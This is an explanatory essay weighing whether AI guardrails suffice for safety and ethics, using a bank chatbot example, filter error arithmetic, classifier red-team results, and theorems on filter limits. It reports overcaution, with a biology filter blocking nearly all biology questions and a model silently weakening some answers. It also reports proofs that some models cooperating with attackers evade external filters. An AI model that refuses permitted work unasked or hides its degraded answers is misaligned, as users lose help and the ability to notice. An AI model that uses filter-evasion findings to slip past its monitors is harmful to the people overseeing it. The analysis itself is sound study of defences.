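# Whether guardrails are enough to make AI systems safe and ethical

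## What guardrails are and what it would mean for them to be enough

In artificial intelligence, a guardrail is a safeguard that an organisation adds to an AI system to keep its behaviour within set limits. The most familiar kind is a filter, a program that checks a system's inputs, outputs or planned actions and blocks some of them. The filter is often itself an AI model. Guardrails became a common topic with the spread of chatbots built on large language models, programs that have learned from vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. These models can produce false statements, abuse or private data as fluently as anything else, and making the model itself perfectly safe is extremely difficult. Burt, Maietta and Posniewski write in *AI guardrails are not enough and governance teams should understand why* that engineers under time pressure usually respond by putting guardrails around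 a powerful general-purpose model, because they can update the guardrails without retraining the model and use one set for many products.

Some people treat layers of such safeguards as the main remedy for the harm AI does. Others agree that they are needed but argue that safety and ethics also depend on what the system is for, who profits from it, how the organisation running it behaves, and whether the people it affects have any say.

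Published definitions of guardrails vary widely in scope. *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (2026) limits the term to mechanisms that allow, deny, delay, escalate or reshape a system's actions while it is running, which excludes documents, company procedures and later audits. Krantz and Jonker (2025), in *What are AI guardrails?*, an explainer for IBM, also include policies and monitoring, and describe AI governance as a "zeroth" guardrail underneath all the others. Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *The SMART+ Framework for AI Systems*, include human oversight too. If the term covers everything that makes AI safer, then guardrails are enough by definition, so the claim that they are enough is informative only under a narrower definition. A reasonable one includes filters, trained refusals, tools that explain results and corrections for bias in data, but excludes laws, incentives,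 company management and affected people's say in decisions.

### One request to a bank's chatbot

According to an explainer by the consulting firm McKinsey, the financial-services company ING built a customer-support chatbot with guardrails that filter out sensitive information and risky advice. Suppose a customer of a bank like this tells its chatbot that she has lost her job, cannot make next month's loan payment and would like to postpone it.

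The developer, the company that built the model, put some of the guardrails in place before she typed anything. It removed account numbers and other personal details from the training data, and may also have corrected the data for bias. If old correspondence shows bank staff granting postponements more readily to some groups of customers than to others, a model that learns from it will tend to do the same. One way to correct such an imbalance is reweighting, which gives some training examples more influence than others. Reweighting is a form of bias mitigation, which covers changes to data, training or decision thresholds that reduce unequal results between groups.

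Another guardrail is part of the trained model itself, not a separate program. The developer trained the model further on examples of acceptable and unacceptable answers, so it is now more likely to decline certain requests, such as one for a tip on shares.

*SoK* (2025), a survey of guardrails against jailbreaks (prompts written to make a model drop its limits), sorts them by whether they act before the input reaches the model, while the model is computing, or after it has produced an output. When the customer's message arrives, an input filter first checks it for jailbreaks, personal data and prompt injections, which are instructions that somebody has planted in material the model has to read. Her message is harmless, so it passes. The bank is the deployer, the organisation that puts the system to use. It has also placed standing instructions before every message, telling the model to keep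 to the bank's business.

Suppose the model drafts a reply that offers her three months' grace when the loan terms allow only one. In the design McKinsey describes, a component called the checker flags the error and a corrector rewrites the passage. A third component, the rail, repeats the checking and correcting until the draft passes or reaches a limit on corrections, and keeps a log. A fourth, the guard, coordinates the others and delivers the corrected message.

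If the chatbot can alter the repayment schedule itself, another program monitors its actions. Access controls, which Krantz and Jonker class as infrastructure guardrails, keep the chatbot out of other customers' accounts. The monitoring program might allow a one-month postponement and send any longer request to an employee. The employee sees a recommendation and some reasons for it, perhaps that the customer's salary has stopped and that she has not missed a payment in two years. If those reasons help the employee notice a mistake, they are also a guardrail. Explainability is the technical term for the degree to which a system lets people see why it gave a particular result.

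Every filter on this route can go wrong in two ways. It can let harmful cases through, and the share it lets through is its miss rate. It can also block a harmless request, which is a false refusal. Krantz and Jonker explain that a low threshold catches more harmful text but also flags more harmless text, and that raising the threshold reduces false alarms but lets some risks through. A bank worried about giving financial advice could easily set its threshold so low that the customer gets no answer about her loan.

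### Laws, and the highway metaphor

Politicians also use "guardrails" to mean laws. *Murphy, Schatz Introduce Legislation to Reverse Trump's State AI Law Moratorium*, a press release from Senator Chris Murphy's office, announces a GUARDRAILS Act, which would repeal President Trump's December 2025 executive order against state regulation of AI. AIP's *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* (2026), an entry in a list of bills, records a Senate proposal to limit the Defense Department's use of AI. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) also uses the word to mean legislation.

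The double meaning of "guardrail" can lead readers to mistake which side of the argument someone is on. In *The Solution to AI's Alignment Problem is Precise Guardrails*, Dhar and Sedoc (2026) use the word to mean legislation and self-monitoring by companies, although the title suggests a firm belief in technical safeguards. They think hard guarantees from the technology itself are practically impossible. "Rule" is the clearer word for what they want. A rule can still require a technical guardrail, and the measures they suggest for AI companions include age verification and the detection of users at risk.

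The term *guardrail* comes from the barrier along a highway, and McKinsey and IBM both explain it that way. *Leashes, not guardrails* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) criticizes this comparison most fully. The paper is about rules, which it prefers to compare to a leash, but most of its criticism also applies to safeguards. A highway barrier works because engineers know in advance where the road goes, and once installed it stays in place and protects drivers without further attention. The paper argues that AI has no single predictable path, because people use it in so many ways and developers keep changing it, and that it needs constant human attention. Its example is a ban on racial variables, which a developer can obey and still produce a model that discriminates, because the model has learned from postal codes that correlate with race.

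*Do we need to stop talking about 'AI guardrails'?* records a debate among staff at the digital agency dxw about whether to keep using the term. Those against it said that when a physical barrier fails, people can usually see the damage and work out what happened. An AI guardrail, they said, may be only an emphatic instruction in a prompt or a second AI checking the first, and in those cases nobody knows how likely it is to fail. Those in favour replied that physical barriers are imperfect too, since motorway barriers corrode and people climb over balcony rails, and that the word is too well established to replace.

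McKinsey describes most guardrails as fully deterministic, meaning that the same input always produces the same output. That seems doubtful when the guardrail is a second language model acting as judge. Even where the description is right, it doesn't show that the guardrail is accurate, since a deterministic filter can give the same wrong verdict every time.

Gasser and Mayer-Schönberger interpret the guardrail metaphor more gently in *Guardrails*, a book about the norms and laws that guide human decisions. In a blog post on the book, also titled *Guardrails*, Bryson reports that they insist guardrails are not walls, because people can climb over or move them, and that good ones are rooted in social structures. Bryson worries that companies, and sometimes governments, increasingly write limits into software that nobody outside those organizations can adjust.

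### Enough for what

Guardrails are enough if they are a sufficient condition for the result we want. A condition is necessary if the result can't happen without it, and sufficient if it brings about the result by itself. Petrol is necessary for driving a petrol car, but a car needs much more than petrol to run. Burt and colleagues similarly call guardrails a "necessary, but wholly insufficient" way of managing risk. An argument for having guardrails therefore doesn't show that we can rely on them alone. For example, a bank would be reckless to run its chatbot without filters, but the filters might still not be enough. Proof that they were insufficient would not give the bank a reason to remove them.

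A system is safe, roughly, if it seldom causes the harms that people want to prevent. It is ethical if its purpose is defensible and it treats people as they ought to be treated. The bank's chatbot might never leak data or misstate a loan term, but the bank might have built it to steer customers in financial difficulty towards expensive refinancing before they hear about postponing payments. Each message would be accurate and lawful, and would pass every filter. Many people would still call the arrangement wrong because of how the bank uses the chatbot, which output filters don't examine. A charity's free AI debt adviser that makes up laws, on the other hand, has an admirable purpose but is unsafe.

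*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) distinguishes the role of making a policy from that of enforcing it. Whoever makes a policy has to justify what it protects or pursues. Whoever enforces it turns that purpose into constraints and applies them, but doing this well cannot show that the purpose was good. The paper adds that compliance with a policy does not establish safety either, since a filter can do harm by withholding information. An example would be the customer who defaults because a false refusal kept her from learning that she could have postponed her payment.

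### Three strengths of the claim

Someone who says guardrails make AI safe may mean that guardrails guarantee safety, that they are the main remedy for AI's harms, or only that they are part of the remedy.

Almost nobody claims that guardrails can guarantee a safe and ethical AI system. McKinsey says they do not ensure that a system will be completely safe, fair or ethical, just as highway barriers do not eliminate road deaths. This admission carries some weight because McKinsey sells guardrails, through a product called Iguazio, and has reason to promise more. Bryson says that guardrails nudge language models towards acceptable outputs but cannot guarantee success.

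Amer and colleagues go further and prove that a general guarantee is impossible. In their model, a policy is a set of forbidden outputs, and a guard is a program that passes or blocks each output. A perfect guard blocks every forbidden output and passes all others. If the language model could produce any finite string of characters, a perfect guard exists if and only if the policy is decidable, meaning that some algorithm can always determine in a finite number of steps whether a given string is forbidden.

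Half of the proof is easy, because anyone who has such an algorithm can use it as the guard. For the other half, suppose someone has a perfect guard. Given any string, they can search through the possible prompts and random choices until they find a combination that makes the model produce that string, then check the guard's verdict. The search always ends because the model can produce every string, so the search and the guard together are an algorithm that decides the policy.

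A ban on a list of phrases is decidable. A ban on programs that would ever perform a harmful action is not, by an argument that goes back to Alan Turing's proof that no algorithm can tell of every program whether it will eventually stop. For an undecidable policy, any guard misjudges infinitely many outputs. (If it misjudged only finitely many, a programmer could in principle list them and patch the guard, which would then be perfect.)

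The theorem is narrower than it may sound. Real models stop at some maximum length, and a perfect guard exists in principle for outputs of limited length, although no single algorithm can produce one for every length if the policy is undecidable. The proof also doesn't establish how often a guard errs in ordinary use. Some policies can be enforced without error, such as a ban on specified actions, if a monitor sees every action a running program takes and can stop each one. A bank can therefore ensure that its chatbot never transfers money if every transfer must go through the monitor, but this doesn't ensure that everything the chatbot writes will be acceptable.

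Engineers who aim for strong assurances are similarly careful. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) argues for symbolic guardrails, which enforce requirements through explicit logic rather than a model's judgement. It reports that these guardrails eliminate a large class of violations without making AI agents less useful, but calls them "not a complete solution" because some requirements depend on judgement. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a future "Scientist AI" that might provide stronger guarantees by vetting another AI's proposed actions before they affect the world. Even this vetting would be a second layer that complements the safeguards already inside the other AI.

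The main-remedy claim has more adherents, though more people seem to act on it than put it in writing. Krantz and Jonker come close when they call guardrails "the infrastructure that makes safe, sustainable innovation possible". The same page advertises IBM's governance software, and they define guardrails so broadly that the sentence commits them to less than it seems to. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) states the claim more plainly, saying that an AI must have built-in guardrails, meaning trained refusals, to keep people from using it for immoral ends. The paper concedes that users can get round them but predicts that they will become more reliable as training methods improve. It rightly adds that human users offer no guarantee of choosing well either. Guardrails should be compared with what would happen without them, not with perfection.

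The best evidence that organisations rely on the claim is second-hand. Burt and colleagues report that technical teams often treat guardrails as the primary safety mechanism rather than a backup. They give no figures, and they have an interest in the matter because all three work at Luminos.AI, two of them in what the company calls legal automation, and their article recommends more testing and monitoring of AI systems. Their report is still believable, because a filter is much cheaper than a new model.

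Most published statements, including those by people who build guardrails, describe them as one part of the remedy. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) introduces a guardrail called RouteGuard and recommends using it within a broader safety pipeline and keeping human oversight where the stakes are high. McKinsey recommends testing, monitoring and other company procedures alongside its guardrails. The World Economic Forum's *Towards responsible AI* (2023) calls for guardrails and for involving legislators and researchers from outside the pioneering companies. *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* argues that independent experts should be able to take part in risk management even if they don't own or control the model.

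These sources agree on less than their shared formula suggests. McKinsey's additions are all within the company that runs the AI. *A Conceptual Model* looks to the ecosystem, meaning the people and organizations, other than the developer, whose choices shape what a system does. They include deployers, users, auditors, regulators and the people the system affects.

So the current dispute is about whether making AI systems safe and ethical depends mostly on guardrails or largely on other things. Suppose a bank's chatbot gives a bad answer to a customer in financial trouble. A bank that takes the first view would add a filter. One that takes the second might add the filter too, but it would also ask whether a chatbot should be handling hardship cases and who gains from having it do so.

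### Six premises

A defender of sufficiency has to get from safeguards on particular inputs and outputs to the conclusion that the whole arrangement is safe and ethical. That takes six premises:

1. People can describe harm in advance, and a filter can recognise it as it passes through.
2. Layers of safeguards make up for each other's gaps.
3. When reasons are visible, people catch the errors that remain.
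4. Unfairness is a measurable flaw that developers can correct.
5. Safe parts make a safe system.
6. A system that works safely and fairly as intended is ethical.

Read strictly, these premises imply the guarantee, which almost nobody defends. With "for the most part" added to each, they support the main-remedy claim, which is the one worth testing. But small doubts about each premise add up. If each had a nine-in-ten chance of being true, and the chances were independent, the chance that all six were true would be only a little more than half. If a premise failed, guardrails would be as useful as before, but something else would have to do the part of the job that the premise covers.

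The premise about recognising harm can hold without a complete list of possible harms. A bank already knows most of its risks, such as leaked account numbers, invented loan terms, and advice it has no licence to give. A filter has to recognise most instances of these, and engineers can add new categories as incidents reveal them.

Layered safeguards can catch harmful messages that a single filter misses. Suppose one filter misses ten of every hundred harmful messages, and a second filter misses one of those ten. One message in the original hundred gets past both, and a third, equally good filter would reduce that to one in a thousand. This arithmetic assumes that the filters fail independently, meaning that one filter's failure doesn't make the next more likely to fail. A more plausible case for layering requires only that the safeguards differ enough in how they work that a message that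 gets past one usually won't get past the rest.

Some errors depend on context that no filter has, so the defender relies on people to catch them. McKinsey's design sends the bank's employees only the flagged or ambiguous cases that call for human reasoning. If the system also shows the reasons for its recommendation, an employee can compare them with what she knows and overrule the recommendation where they do not fit.

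The fairness premise assumes that unfairness can be measured. If the bank's system grants postponements to 60 per cent of applicants in one group and 45 per cent of applicants with similar finances in another, the gap is 15 percentage points. Engineers can then try to shrink it by reweighting the data or moving a threshold, as Amsterdam tried to do with an algorithm for screening welfare applications. A sensible defender of the premise holds that most of the unfairness an AI system adds will show up as unequal results, and that measurable bias in software is easier to correct than unmeasured bias in a loan officer's judgment. She can hold this without claiming that all injustice is measurable.

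Ordinary engineering supports the premise about safe parts. Manufacturers test components before they assemble them, and even Coglianese and Crum, who have doubts about fixed standards for AI, think it reasonable to hold an AI-assisted car brake to the same test as any other brake. Here, a component is one part, such as a model or a filter, and the system is all the parts plus the people and organisations that run them. It is plausible that the system inherits most of its components' safety if engineers test each component for the job it will do and control how the components connect.

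The remaining step is from safe and fair to ethical. Taken without limits, it would approve a system built for any purpose, as long as the system worked well. A better version relies on a division of labour. Legislatures, courts and professional bodies already judge what banks, hospitals and welfare offices may do. If they have accepted a purpose, the only ethical question left about the AI system is whether it carries out that purpose without injuring people or treating some of them worse than others, and guardrails address that question. On this view, we can judge the bank's chatbot without settling whether the bank should be lending money.

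## Whether filters can recognise harm

The case for relying on guardrails begins with the premise that people can describe harm in advance and that a filter can recognise it when it occurs. Engineers usually build a filter by writing a policy, gathering examples, training a model to score new messages, and choosing a threshold.

The policy describes in writing what to block. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, calls the policies behind its filters constitutions. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes one that lets Claude help with college chemistry homework but not with making the chemicals that the Chemical Weapons Convention restricts most tightly. Most modern filters are classifiers, which are programs that sort things into categories. Once the policy is written, the engineers need labelled examples of what it allows and what it blocks. People can write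 these by hand, but Anthropic generates them automatically from the constitution.

A small AI model learns from the examples and gives each new message a score, say from 0 to 1, for how closely it resembles the forbidden ones. Engineers then pick a threshold, and the filter blocks or reroutes any message that scores above it. With Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, a request that triggers the biology filter goes to a less capable model.

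Mistakes can enter at any step. If the policy leaves out some harm, the examples probably will too, and changing the threshold won't fix that. Revising the policy takes longer than moving a threshold. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes several weeks of work on one filter. The company rewrote the constitution, asked experts for comments, produced new training data, retrained the classifier, and checked that it still triggered on dangerous research.

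### Choosing a threshold

Suppose a bank's chatbot receives 100,000 messages a month, and 100 of them are attempts to obtain other customers' data. The bank is considering two thresholds for its filter. The figures are invented.

| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful messages blocked | 95 | 80 |
| Harmful messages missed | 5 | 20 |
| Harmless messages blocked | 1,998 | 200 |
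| Harmless share of all blocked messages | 95% | 71% |

The low threshold blocks fifteen more harmful messages than the high one, but it also blocks about 1,800 more harmless ones. At either setting, most of the messages that the filter blocks are harmless, because harmless messages are far more common. The low threshold blocks 95 of the 100 harmful messages and only 2 per cent of the 99,900 harmless ones, but that 2 per cent is about 2,000 messages.

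In general, let *p* be the share of messages that are harmful, *m* the miss rate, and *f* the share of harmless messages that the filter blocks. The harmless share of everything it blocks is then

*f*(1 − *p*) / [*f*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *m*)*p*].

The bank's filter makes fewer false refusals than correct ones only when *f* is under roughly 0.1 per cent, which is about the share of messages that are harmful. This threshold falls as harmful messages become rarer.

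The low threshold can still be right, depending on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Annoying 1,800 more customers may be worth accepting to prevent fifteen more data thefts. Anthropic made a more extreme choice with Fable 5. Its classifiers sometimes miss dangerous content, so Anthropic deliberately sets them to trigger on some requests that are probably benign, which it calls a safety margin. At launch the margin was so wide that the filter blocked almost all questions about biology, including everyday ones about symptoms and lab results. Anthropic reasoned that help with a biological weapon could be catastrophic, and that the alternative was to withhold the whole model for weeks or months.

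Users can usually tell when a filter has refused them, but not always. Fortune (2026) reported that Fable 5 also weakened its answers to some requests about developing advanced AI without telling the user. People can't complain about a false refusal they don't know about, so the developer loses one way to find out how often the filter is wrong. Even open redirection caused some confusion. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Anthropic's programming tool recorded each switch to the weaker model in a separate log, so outside testers had to search that log to find out which model had answered.

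### What developers' filters achieve

The best published evidence in favour of filters also comes from Anthropic. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes how Anthropic used one filter on inputs and another on outputs to stop Claude from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In tests, 86 per cent of jailbreak attempts succeeded against the model without filters and 4.4 per cent succeeded with them. On a random sample of 5,000 real conversations, the filters raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. They increased the computation required by 23.7 per cent.

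A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) introduced a successor. A check that uses very little computing power runs on every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a stronger classifier, which assesses the answer together with the question. The system can tolerate many false alarms from the first check because each one leads to a second check instead of a refusal. Anthropic reports that the new system refused about one harmless query in 2,000 and needed roughly 1 per cent more computing power. Testers spent 1,700 hours on 198,000 attempts to get past it and found one serious weakness.

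These strong results also show that the trade-off between misses and false refusals is less rigid than the bank's table suggests. With a given filter, moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. But Anthropic built a new filter that was harder to defeat, refused fewer harmless requests and cost less to run.

It is harder to say how far the results extend beyond weapons. They come from the developer's own tests, which measure resistance to deliberate attack, not how often the filters miss harm of every kind in ordinary use. In one respect this understates what filters can do, since a person who asks plainly for something forbidden is presumably easier to stop than a skilled tester. But most people agree about what to forbid on the subject of weapons, and even there legitimate work is hard to separate from dangerous work. Anthropic's examples are live vaccines, which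 scientists make by growing the germ the vaccine protects against, and captopril, a blood-pressure drug developed from research on snake venom toxins. A policy on bad advice to people in debt would be much harder to write.

Later evidence from the same company is mixed. The August 2026 revision of the biology filter cut the number of redirected biology requests by about 85 per cent in Anthropic's testing. Anthropic says the new version still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research (research that could serve good or bad ends). It gives no miss rate, so an outsider can't tell how much of the drop came from a more accurate filter and how much from a more permissive one. In November, Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models, the most capable ones, until it could improve its filters against misuse. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to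 address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as writing that the filters were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". The pause cost the company money, which makes the admission easier to believe. It also suggests that a filter good enough for one model may not be good enough for the next, because a single miss does more damage when the model can do more.

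The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) was written with guidance from more than 100 experts, including nominees of over 30 countries. It calls content filters "very effective" at reducing accidental harm and misuse, though they need extra computing power and remain vulnerable to some attacks. The report is less positive about technical safeguards as a whole. It says they "do not reliably prevent harmful behaviour in all contexts", and that there is little evidence on how well they work across the many real uses of AI, partly because some developers disclose much less than others.

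The two verdicts can both be true, because a filter can prevent most of the harm it was built to prevent and still let through a serious amount, particularly if the harm is severe or there are very many users.

Filters also work only where someone runs them. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, for anyone to download. People who run these open-weight models on their own computers don't have to use the developer's filter, and can retrain the model to undo the refusals it has learned. The developer cannot recall the weights or make anyone install a correction. Bengio and colleagues estimated in February 2026 that the best closed models were less than a year ahead of the best open-weight ones. If so, an ability that is available only with a good filter today may be available without one fairly soon.

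Developers of open-weight models can still remove dangerous material from the training data so that their models never learn it. Bengio and colleagues report that this can work ten times better against harmful retraining than defences added afterwards, though the models may also lose useful knowledge.

### Harm that the text does not show

A filter works from the text it receives. In the results above, the harm is mostly visible in that text, and filters recognise it fairly well. They do much worse when harm depends on facts outside the text, which can happen even when nobody is attacking the system.

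Some of the clearest cases are in cybersecurity, where companies hire testers to break into their networks and find weak points. A tester may type exactly what a criminal would type. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into prohibited uses, high-risk and low-risk dual uses, and benign uses. It says that legitimate and harmful requests in the high-risk dual-use category differ in who is doing the work and with what authorisation. Since the request itself doesn't reliably contain this information, Anthropic aims to block all high-risk dual uses until it has better ways to limit access to people it can trust. A more accurate classifier wouldn't solve the problem, because somebody has to check who the users are.

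Filters can also miss misleading advice. Suppose a bank's chatbot tells a customer that she can postpone a payment without a fee, which is true of most of the bank's loans but not of hers. The sentence is polite, on topic and plausible. Burt and colleagues argue that misleading advice from a chatbot can create the same legal liability as misleading advice from an employee, and that legal standards don't reduce to a list of harmful words. They say that filters tend to be crude because they have to run on every message and must therefore be cheap. Anthropic's figures weaken that explanation, since a classifier that assesses a whole exchange now adds about 1 per cent to the cost. But even a sophisticated filter can't tell that the bank's advice is wrong if it doesn't have the customer's loan terms.

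If the bank gave the filter her loan terms, the filter might well catch the error. More information would prevent many harms of this kind, but the bank has to know which information matters, and some of it isn't in any database. Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2026), in *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains*, give the example of a system that offers calming techniques in a clinic's waiting room. The same generic advice may soothe one patient and make another more distressed.

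Models themselves may be getting better at recognising harm. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that GPT-6 Astra responds more safely than its predecessor in severe cases where the risk comes from the wider context rather than an explicit request, and that it also refuses fewer harmless requests. The overview gives no figures. The reported improvement is in the model's own behaviour, so it is stronger evidence for trained refusals than for filters.

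A filter that checks one answer at a time can also miss discrimination. In the earlier example of a bank that grants postponements to 60 per cent of one group and 45 per cent of another, every refusal may come with a respectable reason. The evidence of unfairness is the difference between the two rates, which no single answer can reveal. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting a gap of that size at the usual level of statistical significance, the bank would need about 170 decisions from each group. Burt and colleagues warn that a system can discriminate without using a banned word, and although they cite no actual cases, the arithmetic supports them. Detecting this harm takes an audit of many decisions rather than a filter.

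Some harm builds up over a conversation. Ramnauth and colleagues describe systems that drift by small steps into an inappropriate role, such as giving advice they were not meant to give or offering reassurance that doesn't fit the user's state of mind. The whole exchange is unacceptable even though each reply is acceptable on its own. A support chatbot instructed to recommend professional help when a user seems at risk of self-harm may still fail to do so if the signs appear gradually over several turns. A filter that scores each reply separately has the same weakness. If the threshold is 0.5 and each of fifty replies scores 0.2, all fifty pass, even if the conversation as a whole is harmful.

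Engineers can design guardrails for this too. Ramnauth and colleagues built one in which a second model, the observer, checks each proposed reply against set limits, using the conversation so far. It can then block the reply, have it rewritten or redirect the conversation. They have used it in small talk, in autism therapy at home and in calming conflicts in schools. They don't claim it offers absolute guarantees, because the observer has to estimate the user's state and social norms are hard to turn into precise limits. Still, their work suggests that part of this gap comes from engineers' choices about what information to give filters, which they could change.

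Protection is probably also weaker in less-used languages. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which chatbots were more likely to take harmful actions in languages with little training data, many of them from the Global South. That research concerns chatbots rather than the filters around them, but filters also learn from examples, and Ramnauth and colleagues note that their coverage of multilingual content can be incomplete. An overall miss rate could easily hide this. If a filter misses 50 per cent of harmful messages in a language that accounts for 1 per cent of them, and 5 per cent in all other languages, its overall miss rate is still under 5.5 per cent, even though the product is much less safe for speakers of that language.

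### A theorem about filters

More information and better training will narrow some of these gaps. But Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that engineering cannot remove some limits, at least for filters outside the model. Their proof concerns filters that have to be quick, whereas Amer and colleagues' proof about perfect guards applied even to guards with unlimited computing time.

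In this setup, engineers can try prompts on the model while they train the filter. Once in use, the filter doesn't have full access to the model's internal workings. It must let ordinary harmless prompts through, since otherwise it could succeed by blocking everything, and it must run much faster than the model.

Their main theorem is that for any sufficiently varied source of harmless prompts, there exist a model and a source of harmful prompts such that no filter of this kind can tell the harmful prompts from the harmless ones. Roughly, this is because the model has time to do a calculation that the filter doesn't. The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which are cryptographic problems that are quick to set but that nobody can solve without a certain amount of computing time. The best-known design relies on the belief that a long chain of squarings has to be done one after another,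 so that extra computers don't help.

Two further versions cover any filter that runs in polynomial time, roughly any filter that is practical to run. They need weaker cryptographic assumptions, but they also assume that the model cooperates with the malicious user. One requires only one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and the other requires public-key encryption.

A fourth result is that for every model, there is another, about as fast, whose outputs are harmful by some standard but which no efficient filter can tell apart from the first model's outputs. This holds even if the filter runs for longer than the model does. The result matters only where harm is hard to judge, because an output filter is easy to build when harm is easy to recognise. Ball and colleagues give the example of a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending the exclusion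 of certain clients.

All four are worst-case results. They show that some models defeat every efficient outside filter, not that all models do, and Ball and colleagues grant that the model they construct may be contrived. The theorems don't give a miss rate for the messages people actually send. File compression has a similar theoretical limit. No program can shrink every possible file without losing information, but compression works in practice because the files people have contain plenty of repetition. Most harmful requests are likewise unlike the ones in the proofs, which are disguised with cryptography. Harm can also occur without any disguise, as when a customer receives wrong advice about her loan.

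Ball and colleagues answer that in cryptography, weaknesses that looked artificial have often led to real attacks. They cite the 2016 theft of more than $60 million from Ethereum, a cryptocurrency network, through a flaw that people had regarded as a theoretical curiosity. This is a good reason not to rely on a filter alone when the attacker is skilled or the model itself may be untrustworthy, but a much weaker reason to doubt filters against ordinary mistakes and casual misuse.

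They also conclude more broadly that intelligence can't be separated from judgment. A filter much weaker than the model may be unable to recognise some harmful prompts. If the filter is just as capable, they ask why anyone would use the untrusted model at all. They raise this question about the proposal to have a "Scientist AI" vet another AI's actions. One possible reply is that checking an answer often takes less work than producing it, so a guard could be trustworthy and adequate without being able to replace the model. The theorem on outputs shows that this reply can't work in every case, but it doesn't show how often it fails.

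Ball and colleagues' theorems concern filters without access to a model's internal activations, the intermediate results it computes while producing an answer. The theorems therefore don't directly apply to the first check in Anthropic's newer system, which reads those activations and uses little compute. Anthropic found that this check and the external classifier each detected things that the other missed.

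## Whether layers of safeguards make up for each other's gaps

Anthropic's two checks miss different things, so running both catches more. The second premise extends this to safeguards in general, claiming that none has to be excellent as long as each catches what the others let through. Engineers call this strategy defence in depth.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's history page *Defense in depth* traces the term to the First World War, when the French and German armies dug connected lines of trenches so that an enemy who broke through the first would still face the others. Nuclear engineers borrowed the term for reactors. The commission's glossary entry of the same title says that the key is "multiple independent and redundant layers of defense", so that nobody relies on one layer alone, however robust it is. The independence of the layers matters a great deal, and it is easy to overlook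 when people apply the idea to AI.

Many AI developers now use defence in depth. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, report that OpenAI lists it among its core safety principles and that Google DeepMind appeals to it as a protection against misuse. According to *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of safety in AI systems that take actions, each layer deals with a different kind of failure and covers some of what the others miss. If somebody has corrupted the information an agent reads, checking its actions can't fully undo the damage, but those checks are still needed even when the information is protected.

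### Slices of Swiss cheese

The best-known picture of layered defences comes from the psychologist James Reason. Reason (2000), in *Human error*, compared each safeguard to a slice of Swiss cheese whose holes keep opening, closing and moving. A hole in one slice usually does no harm because the next slice is solid at that point. An accident happens when the holes in many slices line up for a moment and let a hazard through. (Some accidents involve no failed part at all, which this picture leaves out.)

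*The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* describes the holes as opening at random and lining up by chance. If they always did, nearly every extra slice would help a great deal. But Reason traced many holes to decisions by designers and managers that lead to understaffing, unworkable procedures or alarms nobody trusts. He called these weaknesses latent conditions. They can leave holes open for years, whereas the effects of slips by front-line staff are usually short-lived. One such decision can weaken several slices in the same place. Operators can do this too. At Chernobyl, they switched off successive safety systems before the explosion.

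### When misses multiply

Dung and Mai use arithmetic to show how much the protection from layered safeguards depends on whether they fail independently. Suppose a developer has ten safeguards, each of which fails one time in ten, and harm occurs only if all ten fail. Harm then occurs once in ten billion times if the failures are independent, but one time in ten if they are perfectly correlated, because nine of the safeguards add nothing when all ten always fail together.

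Real safeguards fall somewhere in between. For two layers that check the same cases, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact relation:

joint miss rate = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two layers' separate miss rates, and *ρ* (rho) is the correlation between their misses. It is 0 if each layer is equally likely to miss a case whether or not the other misses it, 1 if they miss exactly the same cases, and negative if they tend to miss different ones.

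If two filters each miss 10 per cent of harmful messages, together they miss 1 per cent when *ρ* is 0, 2.8 per cent when it is 0.2, and 5.5 per cent when it is 0.5. Even at 0.5, the second filter stops nearly half of the harmful messages that the first lets through, so correlated layers still help. But multiplying their miss rates underestimates how many harmful messages get past both.

Correlation also matters more as the filters get better. If each filter misses only 1 per cent and *ρ* is 0.2, the pair misses about 0.21 per cent, 21 times as much as two independent filters would. For the 10 per cent filters, the same correlation less than tripled the miss rate.

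Cases that every layer misses for the same reason limit how much extra layers can help. *SAGE* (2026), which proposes layered guardrails for generative AI, proves that adding layers cannot certify a joint miss rate below the share of failures with a common cause. Suppose one in every hundred harmful messages to a bank's chatbot is in a language that none of its filters can process, and each filter independently misses a tenth of the rest. One filter misses 10.9 per cent of harmful messages, two miss about 2 per cent, three miss 1.1 per cent, and ten still miss slightly over 1 per cent. The bank would do better to replace one of the ten with a filter that can process the language.

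### Copies that fail together

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and exploded about 40 seconds into its flight sequence. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) explains that the rocket had two units for measuring its orientation and movement, one active and one on standby, with identical hardware and software. The same error in converting a number from one format to another shut down both units at almost the same moment, so the standby unit could not take over.

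The board blamed the Ariane programme's habit of planning only for random hardware faults. A spare unit is a sensible precaution against those, since two working machines rarely fail at the same moment, but it doesn't protect against a software fault when both units run the same program.

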